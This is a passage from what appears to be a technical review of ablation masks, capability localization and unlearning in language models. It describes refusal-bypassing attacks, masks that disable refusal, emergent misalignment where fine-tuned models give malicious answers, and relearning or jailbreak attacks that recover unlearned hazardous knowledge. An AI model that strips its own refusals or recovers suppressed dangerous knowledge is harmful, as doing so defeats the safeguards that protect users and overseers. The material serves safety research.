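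The transfer between harms is stronger evidence than the lack of overlap with trivia, because set difference had already excluded weights that rank highly on ordinary tasks. Harmful answers and trivia would be most likely to share those weights.

### Alignment training makes harmful answers easier to separate

After a model learns to predict text, developers use alignment training to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues suspected that alignment training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies from successive stages of training, by trying many mask sizes on each copy.

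The table shows the largest percentage reduction in harmfulness achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 points. The second column comes from an attack that leaves the model some ability to refuse, and the third from the same attack with refusals disabled.

| Stage of training | Refusals possible | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 55% | Not tested |
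| Training on long texts | 78% | Not tested |
| Training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After the model was trained on example answers, the mask seemed to work well, but much of the effect came from extra refusals and disappeared once the model could no longer refuse. A mask could disrupt harmful answers directly only after the model had learned to prefer some answers over others. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the model at the earlier stage. Masking reduced its harmful answers by 90 percent when it could refuse and by 40 percent when it couldn't.

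Each OLMo stage also includes other kinds of training, so the comparison can't establish that preference training caused the change. Orgad and colleagues say that establishing this would take a controlled experiment. They also found that separation varied with model size in the Qwen family. There was none at 1.5 billion weights, separation with significant side effects at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

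### Producing, refusing and explaining

Orgad and colleagues looked for a double dissociation between harmful answers and refusals. In brain research, an example would be finding damage that impairs speech but not comprehension, and other damage that impairs comprehension but not speech. The first finding alone is weaker evidence, because comprehension may just be the easier task. To disable refusal, the researchers zeroed the weights with the most positive scores for harmful answers.

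| Model and mask | Harmfulness | Refusal rate | Explanation quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 0.55 | 85% | 4.6 |
| Harmful answers disabled | 0.04 | 99% | 4.2 |
| Refusal disabled | 0.73 | 6% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, intact | 0.17 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Harmful answers disabled | 0.00 | 100% | 3.9 |
| Refusal disabled | 0.78 | 4% | 3.7 |

The intact models and the models with harmful answers disabled were tested with an attack that bypasses refusal, both for harmfulness and for their ability to explain why a request is harmful. The attack was unnecessary for models in which a mask had disabled refusal.

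Harmful answers and refusals do show the double dissociation. This is partly because of how the weights were chosen, since Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal by zeroing weights they expected to suppress harmful answers. But scoring the weights on refusals instead, as Wei and colleagues had done, gave a similar pattern with a mask about 2,600 times larger.

The claim that understanding of harm survives is less well supported. Without the attack, the models with harmful answers disabled refused almost every request to explain a danger. With it, their explanations were good but worse than before the weights were zeroed, especially in Qwen. Llama still recognised every harmful request, but it labelled 32 percent of harmless ones as harmful, compared with 2 percent for the intact model. Orgad and colleagues couldn't disable recognition of harm in Llama without also damaging trivia accuracy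 and the coherence of its text, so for some pairs of these abilities they couldn't disable each one while leaving the other intact.

Refusal also depended on fewer layers than harmful answers did. Zeroing the chosen refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as zeroing them throughout the model. A similar search found no narrow band of layers for harmful answers, and in both Qwen models, zeroing the chosen weights in even half of the layers wasn't enough.

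The models recovered after further training on only 30 harmful examples, which suggested that the masks had not erased the models' knowledge. The recovery was incomplete, because some of the new answers had the right format and vocabulary but no usable detail.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a chat model on bad advice about one subject can make it give malicious answers about unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues tested whether a mask applied before the training could prevent this spread. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each subject, they:

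1. Trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 examples of bad advice.
2. Had this copy answer 1,000 other prompts on the same subject.
3. Used these answers to choose weights, and zeroed those weights in the original model.
4. Trained the masked model on the same 5,000 examples.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training. For every subject, the masked models gave fewer such answers than the unmasked ones but learned to give the bad advice just as well, so the mask had not simply prevented learning. In most cases, a mask chosen for one subject also reduced emergent misalignment when the training used another.

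Matched random masks had no such effect. Masks chosen for harmful answers helped only occasionally, which suggests that answering harmful requests and emergent misalignment depend on largely different weights. Masking sometimes weakened other abilities. In Qwen-14B, the mask chosen from the sports advice significantly reduced coding ability. This experiment also tests a different kind of necessity, since the model needs the zeroed weights for what it will learn later, not for something it can already do.

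### Zeroing attention heads

A mask can also switch off larger units. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set the output of whole attention heads to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, few enough to test one at a time, but choosing five in succession this way takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 to 200 for most tasks because they used compressed sensing, which recovers a list of mostly zero values from a small number of combined measurements.

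To find heads that matter for maths in Llama, they evaluated the model on 100 problems under each of 100 random masks. Each mask switched off about 20 heads, so every head was off about twice. Suppose that the intact model scores 80 percent. If it scores 50 with heads A and B off, 80 with B and C off, and 50 with A and D off, the simplest explanation is that losing A costs 30 points. With many heads and noisy scores, the same reasoning becomes a regression that minimises

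(1/2M)‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

Here y lists the accuracy under each of the M masks, β₀ is the accuracy with every head on, and Φ has a one wherever a mask switched a head off. Each entry of x estimates how much switching off one head changes the accuracy. The L1 penalty sets most of these entries to zero, and the heads with the most negative entries are the ones to test. The regression assumes that the effects of switching off several heads add up, so it can miss heads that compensate for each other.

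Zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 41 points, from 78.5 percent, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. Zeroing the same heads lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. Zeroing five random heads lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by only 6 points. Replacing the selected heads' output with its average instead of zero still lowered it by 36 points, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of zero.

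Bair and colleagues also found heads for coding, rhyming and swearing across six models of 1 to 14 billion weights. The effects of zeroing them varied widely. For example, zeroing the coding heads lowered performance by 49 points in Qwen2.5-3B but only 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Like Orgad and colleagues, they claim that the components they found are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, since models that kept little besides the selected heads performed poorly.

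Using heads instead of weights makes direct testing practical and removes the need for gradients, so a score such as the number of swear words in an answer is enough. But zeroing one head's output in Llama-3.1-8B has the same effect as zeroing the 524,288 weights that pass it on to the rest of the model. Five heads therefore amount to about 2.6 million weights, or 0.03 percent of the model, which is more than 30 times as many as B-TAP zeroed to reduce harmful answers.

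A single head can also serve many tasks. The search sometimes returned such "universal heads", which Bair and colleagues excluded from the task-specific results. Zeroing one of these in Llama's second layer cut the maths score from 78.5 to 1.2 percent and coding scores to zero. The model often repeated the same sentence or gave every multiple-choice option an extremely low probability. The main results therefore show little damage to other tasks partly because they leave such heads out.

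The search was also noisy. With 100 masks, it found on average only a third of the five heads that mattered most when zeroed individually. With 300 masks, it found 53 percent. The noise matters less than it might seem, because two heads accounted for most of the loss in maths. Earlier research had identified both as arithmetic heads, one attending to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

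Hazardous knowledge was harder to isolate. Bair and colleagues tested models with multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing five heads lowered the scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. In the two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head lowered all three scores to chance, along with the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Three other general benchmarks were unaffected. The head seems to help with answering this kind of multiple-choice question, whatever the subject. Without the MMLU test, zeroing it could have looked like removing hazardous knowledge.

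### The results side by side

The table's figures for harmful answers come from the combined attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The B-TAP percentages are shares of the model's weights, and the head percentages are shares of its heads.

| Capability and method | Unit | Share zeroed | Effect | Collateral damage | Controls or comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text, BalancedSubnet, Pythia-6.9B | Weight | Tuned by search | Recited passages fell from 89.3% to 6.5% | Perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7 | Without the term for other text, perplexity reached 29.4 |
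| Reciting memorised text, curvature edit, OLMo-2-7B | Curvature component | All but those with the most curvature | Less recitation, including unlisted passages | Worse arithmetic and factual recall | BalancedSubnet suppressed less unlisted text |
| Harmful answers, B-TAP, Llama-3.1-8B | Weight | At most 0.001% | Harmfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.35 | Refusals of harmless financial questions rose from 2% to 70% | Random weights had no effect; next-ranked weights had a weaker one |
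| Emergent misalignment, B-TAP, three models | Weight | At most 0.01% | Fewer misaligned answers on other subjects | Worse coding in one case | Random weights had no effect |
| Trivia, B-TAP, three models | Weight | Range of sizes | Accuracy fell as the mask grew | Harmful answers declined in proportion | Harmful answers could be reduced with little loss of trivia accuracy |
| Maths, compressed sensing, Llama-3.1-8B | Head | 5 of 1,024 (0.5%) | Accuracy fell by 41 points | General benchmarks fell by 1 point | Five random heads cost 6 points |
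| Hazardous knowledge, compressed sensing, Llama-3.1-8B | Head | 5 of 1,024 (0.5%) | Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.2 points | General benchmarks fell by about 1 point | In smaller models, one head affected MMLU equally |

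## Does a mask that disables a capability show where it is stored?

If zeroing a small set of weights reliably disables one capability and spares the others, while random masks of the same size do neither, then those weights must be doing something the capability needs. This is causal evidence, and in one respect it is stronger than evidence from a probe, which can find information in a layer even if the model never uses it. The masks that Orgad and colleagues used against harmful answers meet these conditions.

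A mask that disables a capability doesn't show that the capability is stored in the masked weights. Checking this would require knowing where the model stores the capability, which nobody knows for ordinary models. A second localization method can't settle the question because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each sentence, they picked 0.1 percent of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. They then used five localization methods to look for those neurons.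 The best method learned a mask with the hard concrete distribution. When it selected 0.5 percent of the neurons, it found over 80 percent of the trained ones in three of four models. That selection was five times as large as the trained set, so at most a fifth of the selected neurons were correct.

They also tested passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training, where the true location is unknown. For each passage, they zeroed the 0.5 percent of neurons that the same method ranked highest. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of the passage's words that the model predicts correctly.

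| Model | Target passage | Other memorised passages | Target passage, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | −57.1 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −53.2 | −10.5 | −0.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −57.7 | −14.7 | −0.2 |

Zeroing the chosen neurons has a large effect on the target passage, and zeroing random neurons doesn't reproduce it, but the chosen neurons aren't specific to one passage. Zeroing the neurons for one postal address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues say that either the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The method's loss may also be a reason, because it rewards a small set of neurons that can reproduce the target and has no term for other passages. The method can therefore choose neurons needed for all memorised text without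 penalty.

These experiments are fair evidence that masks find weights connected with what a model has learned, but "stored" is a stronger claim than "needed". In the ordinary sense of the word, a weight stores a fact if its value would have been different had the model learned a different answer. A model can need a weight to state a fact even if the weight doesn't meet that condition.

### 64 facts and one readout weight

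Suppose a model has learned the answers to 64 yes-or-no questions. The weight sᵢ stores the answer to question i as 1 for yes or −1 for no. The model accepts questions in two formats. A direct question gives the output r₁·sᵢ, and a multiple-choice question gives r₂·sᵢ, where r₁ = r₂ = 1. The model answers yes if the output is positive, answers no if it is negative, and gives no answer if it is zero.

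The readout weights r₁ and r₂ pass on whatever the fact weights hold. r₁ stores none of the facts, because it would equal 1 for all 2⁶⁴ possible sets of answers to the 64 questions.

Now suppose that a researcher trains an ablation mask on the direct questions, with the loss

L = (target questions still answered) + (retained questions lost) + λ·(weights zeroed).

There are no retained questions yet, and the sparsity penalty λ is 0.1. With no mask, the loss is 64. Zeroing all the fact weights lowers it to 6.4, but zeroing r₁ alone lowers it to 0.1, so the search chooses r₁. Zeroing this one weight out of 66 removes all 64 answers, while zeroing a random fact weight would remove only one. The result only looks like precise localization, because the model still answers all 64 questions correctly when the researcher asks them in the multiple-choice format, which uses r₂.

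Suppose the model must also still answer ten questions on another subject. It stores those answers in ten other weights and reads them out through r₁ when the questions are direct. Zeroing r₁ now makes the model fail the direct form of these ten questions, so the best mask changes.

| Retained questions that use r₁ | λ | Loss if r₁ is zeroed | Loss if the 64 fact weights are zeroed | Best mask | Target facts left in multiple choice |
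|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.4 | r₁ | 64 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 64 fact weights | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 12.8 | r₁ | 64 |

The facts are in the same 64 weights in every row. The mask finds them only when more than 63λ retained questions use r₁, a condition that depends on the experiment rather than the model. All three masks also score the same on direct questions.

The first mask shows that direct answers need r₁, but it does not show where the facts are stored. Similar cases occur in real experiments. Bayazit and colleagues got a small mask when they trained without a retain term, and the output-tracing masks of Guo and colleagues failed on multiple-choice questions.

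### When two weights do the same job

In the example above, each fact has a single copy. Suppose instead that two parallel weights each add 1 to a total, and that the model shows some behaviour whenever the total is above 0.5. Zeroing either weight leaves a total of 1, so the behaviour remains, while zeroing both removes it. Testing one weight at a time would therefore miss both.

A learned mask can find two weights that must both be zeroed to disable a behaviour. But if a retained task also needs the first weight, zeroing it would harm that task, so the search may keep it. Zeroing only the second weight would not disable the behaviour, so the search may keep that one too. The second weight may therefore play a part in the behaviour even though the mask leaves it in place.

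Redundancy also makes the result depend on the random seed. With a threshold of 0.5, either weight is enough, so a keep mask that has to be small will retain only one. Two searches can therefore return correct masks that have no weights in common. With a threshold of 1.5, the behaviour needs both weights, and the ablation mask becomes arbitrary instead, because zeroing either weight is enough to disable the behaviour. This may be why the masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained with different seeds overlapped so little.

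Chang and colleagues found signs that such interactions matter in real models. One of their five methods zeroed each neuron separately and chose those whose loss did the most damage. In Pythia-2.8B, zeroing the chosen neurons together lowered accuracy on the target passage by 25.9 points, compared with 53.2 for the learned mask, so the effect of losing one neuron is evidently a poor guide to the effect of losing many.

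### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Zero is often an abnormal value for a neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5.5 when the answer is yes and 4.5 when it is no, and later layers have adapted to values around 5. Setting the activity to zero removes the difference that carries the answer, but it also removes a constant of about 5 that later layers received on every input. If the model then fails, either loss could be the cause.

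Mean ablation replaces the activity with its average, here 5, which removes the answer and leaves the constant in place. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activity on another prompt chosen at random. That value is one the neuron actually takes, which the mean may not be. If a neuron's activity is always either 0 or 10, for example, its mean of 5 never occurs.

The same idea works for single weights. Zeroing a weight w that multiplies an input x removes w·x from the next unit's input. Adding w·x̄ to that unit's bias, where x̄ is the average of x, puts the constant part back. If this restores the capability, the capability needed the constant and not the information that the weight carried.

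The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that zero, mean and resample ablation can lead to different circuits for the same model and task. (A circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a task.) However, Bair and colleagues got similar results whether they zeroed their maths heads or replaced the heads' output with its average. Chang and colleagues used only zeros, which they list as a limitation.

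Later layers can also compensate for what a mask removes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this kind. In GPT-2, some attention heads supply the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. When researchers disabled these heads, "backup" heads that had been mostly inactive took over. Other researchers removed whole layers and saw a similar takeover, which they called the hydra effect.

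Compensation distorts the results in two ways. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the score of the right name, while a backup head adds nothing until the main head is zeroed, and then adds 2. Zeroing the main head lowers the score by only 1, which understates its normal role. A mask that removes the behaviour must also disable the backup, so it will include weights that contribute nothing to the answer in the intact model.

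### Editing works in random places too

Researchers often support a claim about where a capability is stored by editing the model there and checking that its behaviour changes as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component is necessary or the best one to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case in which the evidence looked excellent but the localization was wrong.

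Wang and Veitch started from a technique by Li and colleagues that makes a model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of 16 attention heads. The technique selects the heads whose activity best allows a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Wang and Veitch tested it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They multiplied a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, so that evasive answers didn't count as a success. Changing the selected heads worked far better than changing random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

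But the choice of heads and the vectors came from the same measurements, so the technique might have produced poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the model without restricting the edit to particular heads. At random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the unrestricted training by themselves. Probes did not do well at any of these five. The original 16 heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability a model gives to fixed answers and not what it writes. Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits by themselves are little or no evidence of where a behaviour is encoded.

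This doesn't apply directly to ablation masks, because a trained edit can add a behaviour to a head that had no part in it before, while zeroing can only remove something. Wang and Veitch say the strongest standard for localization would be showing that a location is unique, or at least necessary, and an ablation mask tests necessity.

But their experiment exposes a weakness in the usual control, a matched random mask. The random heads looked useless until they were given an edit tailored to them. In a masking experiment, the search picks the best weights out of millions, while the random mask involves no search. A fairer comparison would train a second mask that is barred from using any weight in the first. If the second mask disables the capability just as well at a similar size, the first one didn't find the only place where the capability is vulnerable.

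### How many answers can a search find?

In a small enough network, researchers can test every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then went through the possible keep masks, running each selected part of the network on its own, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't lead to a single explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

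Méloux and colleagues also counted the ways of reading each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when a network had to learn up to four operations at once. They had expected this because a network with more tasks may use a smaller part of itself for each one. If so, tiny networks trained on one task may overstate the problem for language models, though they argue that this has yet to be shown.

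Chen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2, using the task with Mary and John. They masked edges, the connections through which one head or MLP layer reads another's output, and zeroed everything outside the mask. After finding one set of edges that was enough for the task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and GPT-2 produced the right name in every test sentence with either set alone. The sets shared 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two sets. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

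Removing either set from the full model cut accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names. By that test, each set is necessary as well as sufficient. Yet the second set can do the task by itself, and removing the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges in place. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the many edges outside the second set that are still switched on interfere with it. A network that fails after an ablation may therefore still contain most of another solution.

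Chen and colleagues conclude that language models normally have several mechanisms for one task, and not just as a response to damage. Their experiment may not be enough to show this, because GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges, which gives a search for a keep mask considerable freedom to build a new solution, as Zhou and colleagues' supermasks did in untrained networks.

Searches without such a penalty still disagree, though less. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for a number-comparison task in GPT-2 small, found with different settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches did narrow down the location. But only 7 edges appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

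Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues studied how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the words were in the training data. Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but the edges that seemed specific to one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests told the two apart.

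*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found with different prompts, metrics, types of ablation and other choices. These circuits were more alike than random ones of the same size, but their behavior was almost uncorrelated. So different masks for a capability may not be interchangeable.

Some methods give stable answers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) bases each circuit on 1,000 random deletions and repeats the procedure with 40 seeds on 100 classes of images. The circuits overlapped by 97 percent on average, and by more than 95 percent even for the ten least stable classes. This is strong evidence against random variation in the search, but a stable result may still not show where a capability is stored. In the example with 64 facts, every search with no retained questions would return r₁.

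### Controls that strengthen the claim

Five controls help separate these possibilities. The last column shows how the mask on r₁ would perform in each, starting from the version with no retained questions.

| Control | What it rules out | Result for r₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random masks | Zeroing any weights of this number and size has the same effect | Passes: a random fact weight costs one answer |
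| Several seeds, with overlap measured | The choice of weights is an accident of one search | Passes: every search finds r₁ |
| Varied retain sets | The weights also serve tasks that the first retain set left out | Fails: the mask moves to the fact weights |
| New prompt formats | The weights serve only one way of asking | Fails: all 64 facts return |
| Complementary keep mask | The weights only pass on what other weights hold | Fails: r₁ alone answers nothing |

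Random masks should match the real mask in the number and size of the weights they remove from each layer, as they did in Orgad and colleagues' study. A second mask trained on the remaining weights makes this control much stricter.

Researchers should compare the overlap between masks from different seeds with the overlap expected by chance, and then check whether the masks have the same effects. If overlap is low, equal effects point to redundancy, while different effects suggest that each search found something different. Overlap also depends on the unit being masked. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers overlap even for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Two masks over large components can therefore overlap simply because every task needs those components.

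Retain sets should include material that resembles the forget set in format as well as in subject. Adding this material means retraining the mask, because retesting the old mask shows only whether it damages performance on that material, not whether the search would now choose other weights. The data used to find a circuit can greatly affect which tasks the circuit works for. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found on an equal mixture of two tasks worked for both, while circuits found on either task alone did not.

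Testing a mask on another question format is useful only if the search did not use that format. If the forget set in the example included both direct and multiple-choice questions, zeroing r₁ and r₂ would give a loss of 0.2, still far below the 6.4 for zeroing the fact weights, so the search would still choose r₁ and r₂. The mask would pass the test on both formats, but a third format with its own readout would again recover every fact. Language models may well have such separate routes, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits.

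A complementary keep mask retains the weights that the ablation mask zeroed. Zeroing all the other weights does too much damage to a language model, and Orgad and colleagues' model collapsed when they tried it. Panigrahi and colleagues used a more informative method for fine-tuned skills, resetting the other weights to their values in a version of the model that never learned the capability. In the example, copying r₁ into a model with working readouts but no facts would add nothing, while copying the 64 fact weights would supply every answer in both formats, which would be good evidence that those weights store the facts. This test requires a version of the model that lacks only the knowledge in question. Researchers have such a version when they added the knowledge themselves, but not for most of what a model learns in pretraining.

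## Does masking remove knowledge or only block access to it?

Setting a weight to zero erases whatever its old value encoded, but the weights outside the mask may still hold the targeted fact, or most of what the model needs to rebuild it. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train the zeroed weights again.

### What would count as removal?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose that the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the answer, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, this means

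I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

In the earlier example with 64 yes-or-no facts, each fact weight holds one bit. Zeroing the readout weight r₁ leaves all 64 bits in the model, while zeroing the 64 fact weights removes them all. If the model has two copies of a fact, zeroing one copy leaves the bit intact. The pattern of zeros can also reveal an answer. If a search zeroes weight a for yes and weight b for no, anyone can read the answer by checking which weight is zero.

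A small calculation shows how easily training can undo a mask. Suppose the two-weight chain y = w₂ · (w₁ · x) should triple its input, and we train it for one step on x = 1 with the loss ½(y − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is (y − 3)·w₁ for w₂ and (y − 3)·w₂ for w₁.

| Starting point | w₁ | w₂ | Output after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask zeroes w₂ | 3 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Mask zeroes w₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
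| New network | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

When the mask zeroes w₂, the number 3 is still in w₁ and makes the gradient for w₂ large, so a single step almost restores the right output. When the mask zeroes w₁, the 3 is gone, but the network still learns much faster than a new one because w₂ already passes numbers through. Relearning a fact faster than a new network therefore doesn't prove that the fact survived. The fair comparison is with a model that learned everything except the fact.

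### What each test can prove

Asking for a fact in a new format can show that it is still in the weights, but if the model fails, the fact may not be gone, because another format might still retrieve it.

Probes test whether a fact can be read from the model's internal activity, but a fact can be in the weights without showing up there. Suppose a weight k passes a question to a weight s that stores the fact, so that the output is r·(s·(k·x)). Zeroing k makes all later activity zero, so no probe can tell a yes from a no, although s still holds the answer. Deeb and Roger point to a real case involving RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the information.

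Retraining on the forgotten facts themselves is a stronger attack, but it supplies the answers. Any model will learn them eventually, so the test has to measure how fast it does. Deeb and Roger object that such tests usually lack a reliable baseline. If the facts return after 50 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the model recovered them or learned them again.

Their own test avoids this by splitting the forgotten facts at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker retrains the model on T and measures accuracy on V. Both sets were unlearned, so retraining on T can undo whatever hides the facts in V without supplying them. A good unlearning method keeps accuracy on V low even under the best attack of this kind.

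This works only if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. The facts about basketball players that Guo and colleagues tested aren't independent, because they all have the same answer. Independent facts are hard to collect. When Deeb and Roger removed related questions from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, only 785 of 3,260 questions were left. Skills are even harder to separate, and Deeb and Roger note that the ability to write code is hard to divide into two independent halves.

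### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 95 percent of the held-out questions correctly before masking and 5 percent afterwards. Researchers then retrain the masked model on the other half of the facts, and its accuracy on the held-out questions rises to 60 percent. A model that never learned any of these facts reaches 8 percent after the same retraining.

The baseline of 8 percent covers what the retraining itself can teach, such as the question format and which answers are common. The other 52 points must come from something the mask left behind. If the original model still scores 95 percent after the same retraining, the recovered share is

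(60 − 8) / (95 − 8) ≈ 0.60.

Deeb and Roger used 157 questions in each split. With that many held-out questions, sampling error on the 60 percent would be about 8 points either way, so the gap is far too large to be noise. The mask had mostly blocked access to the facts. It may not have removed the other 40 percent either, because a better attack might recover more.

If the never-trained model also reached 60 percent, the retraining alone could explain the whole rise, because a model could guess the held-out facts from the others. The test then wouldn't show whether the mask removed the knowledge or only blocked access to it. The researchers would have to start again with facts that are more independent of each other.

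### Facts from pretraining and planted facts

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), and training on random wrong answers. None of these methods masks weights. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They kept only runs in which the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on the retain set.

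The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one series of RMU runs, retraining still recovered the facts when the unlearning was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25 percent.

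They also planted facts by training the model on the birth years of invented people. For these facts, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years. It reached at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices.

The control matters because the recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovery. If the original model scores close to 100 percent on the planted facts, a model with no trace of them would still have a recovery rate of about 31 percent, so a rate below 35 percent means almost no recovery. Lucky guesses also mean that the 88 percent rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original accuracy was 70 percent and the guessing rate was 25 percent, the model recovered about 81 percent of the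 original accuracy above chance.

In an earlier version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong answers, which reversed the conclusion.

Planted facts are convenient for testing a mask because the model from before the planting serves as a baseline that was never trained on them. But a mask that removes planted facts may not work as well on facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that planted facts are more superficial and easier to remove, though they tried only one planted dataset.

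They also checked that their test could detect knowledge that was still in the model. They taught a model the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the second half. The first half couldn't change during the unlearning, so it still held the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent. This is similar to a mask that disables a readout but leaves the fact weights unchanged.

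### Relearning results from 2025 and 2026

Newer unlearning methods often fail too. *BLADE* (2026) proposes one and reports that a single pass of training on the forgotten facts worsened the results of both its own method and a recent rival. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated samples did not. Samples about hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the unlearning had probably blocked access to both subjects in a similar way.

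Some unlearning methods resist retraining better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining on two of five forgotten topics recovered 3 of 60 answers on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on the forget set and compared them with a model originally trained without it. Models unlearned with the paper's own method relearned the set faster than that model learned it, but more slowly than models unlearned with several common methods, which recovered the knowledge rapidly.

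Several of these studies also show how the comparison can mislead. A common measure is the rise in accuracy during retraining, which depends on the model's starting accuracy. A model that goes from 30 to 60 percent gains three times as much as one that goes from 50 to 60, although both finish with the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares held-out accuracy after retraining between models that had almost the same forget accuracy beforehand.

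Retraining can also repair general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that gradient ascent had broken. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forget set by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26 to 55 percent. On its own, the 17-point gain would have looked like the return of specific knowledge. Researchers could check for the same problem in a masked model by measuring its accuracy on unrelated tasks before and after retraining.

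### Why failing to recover a fact proves less

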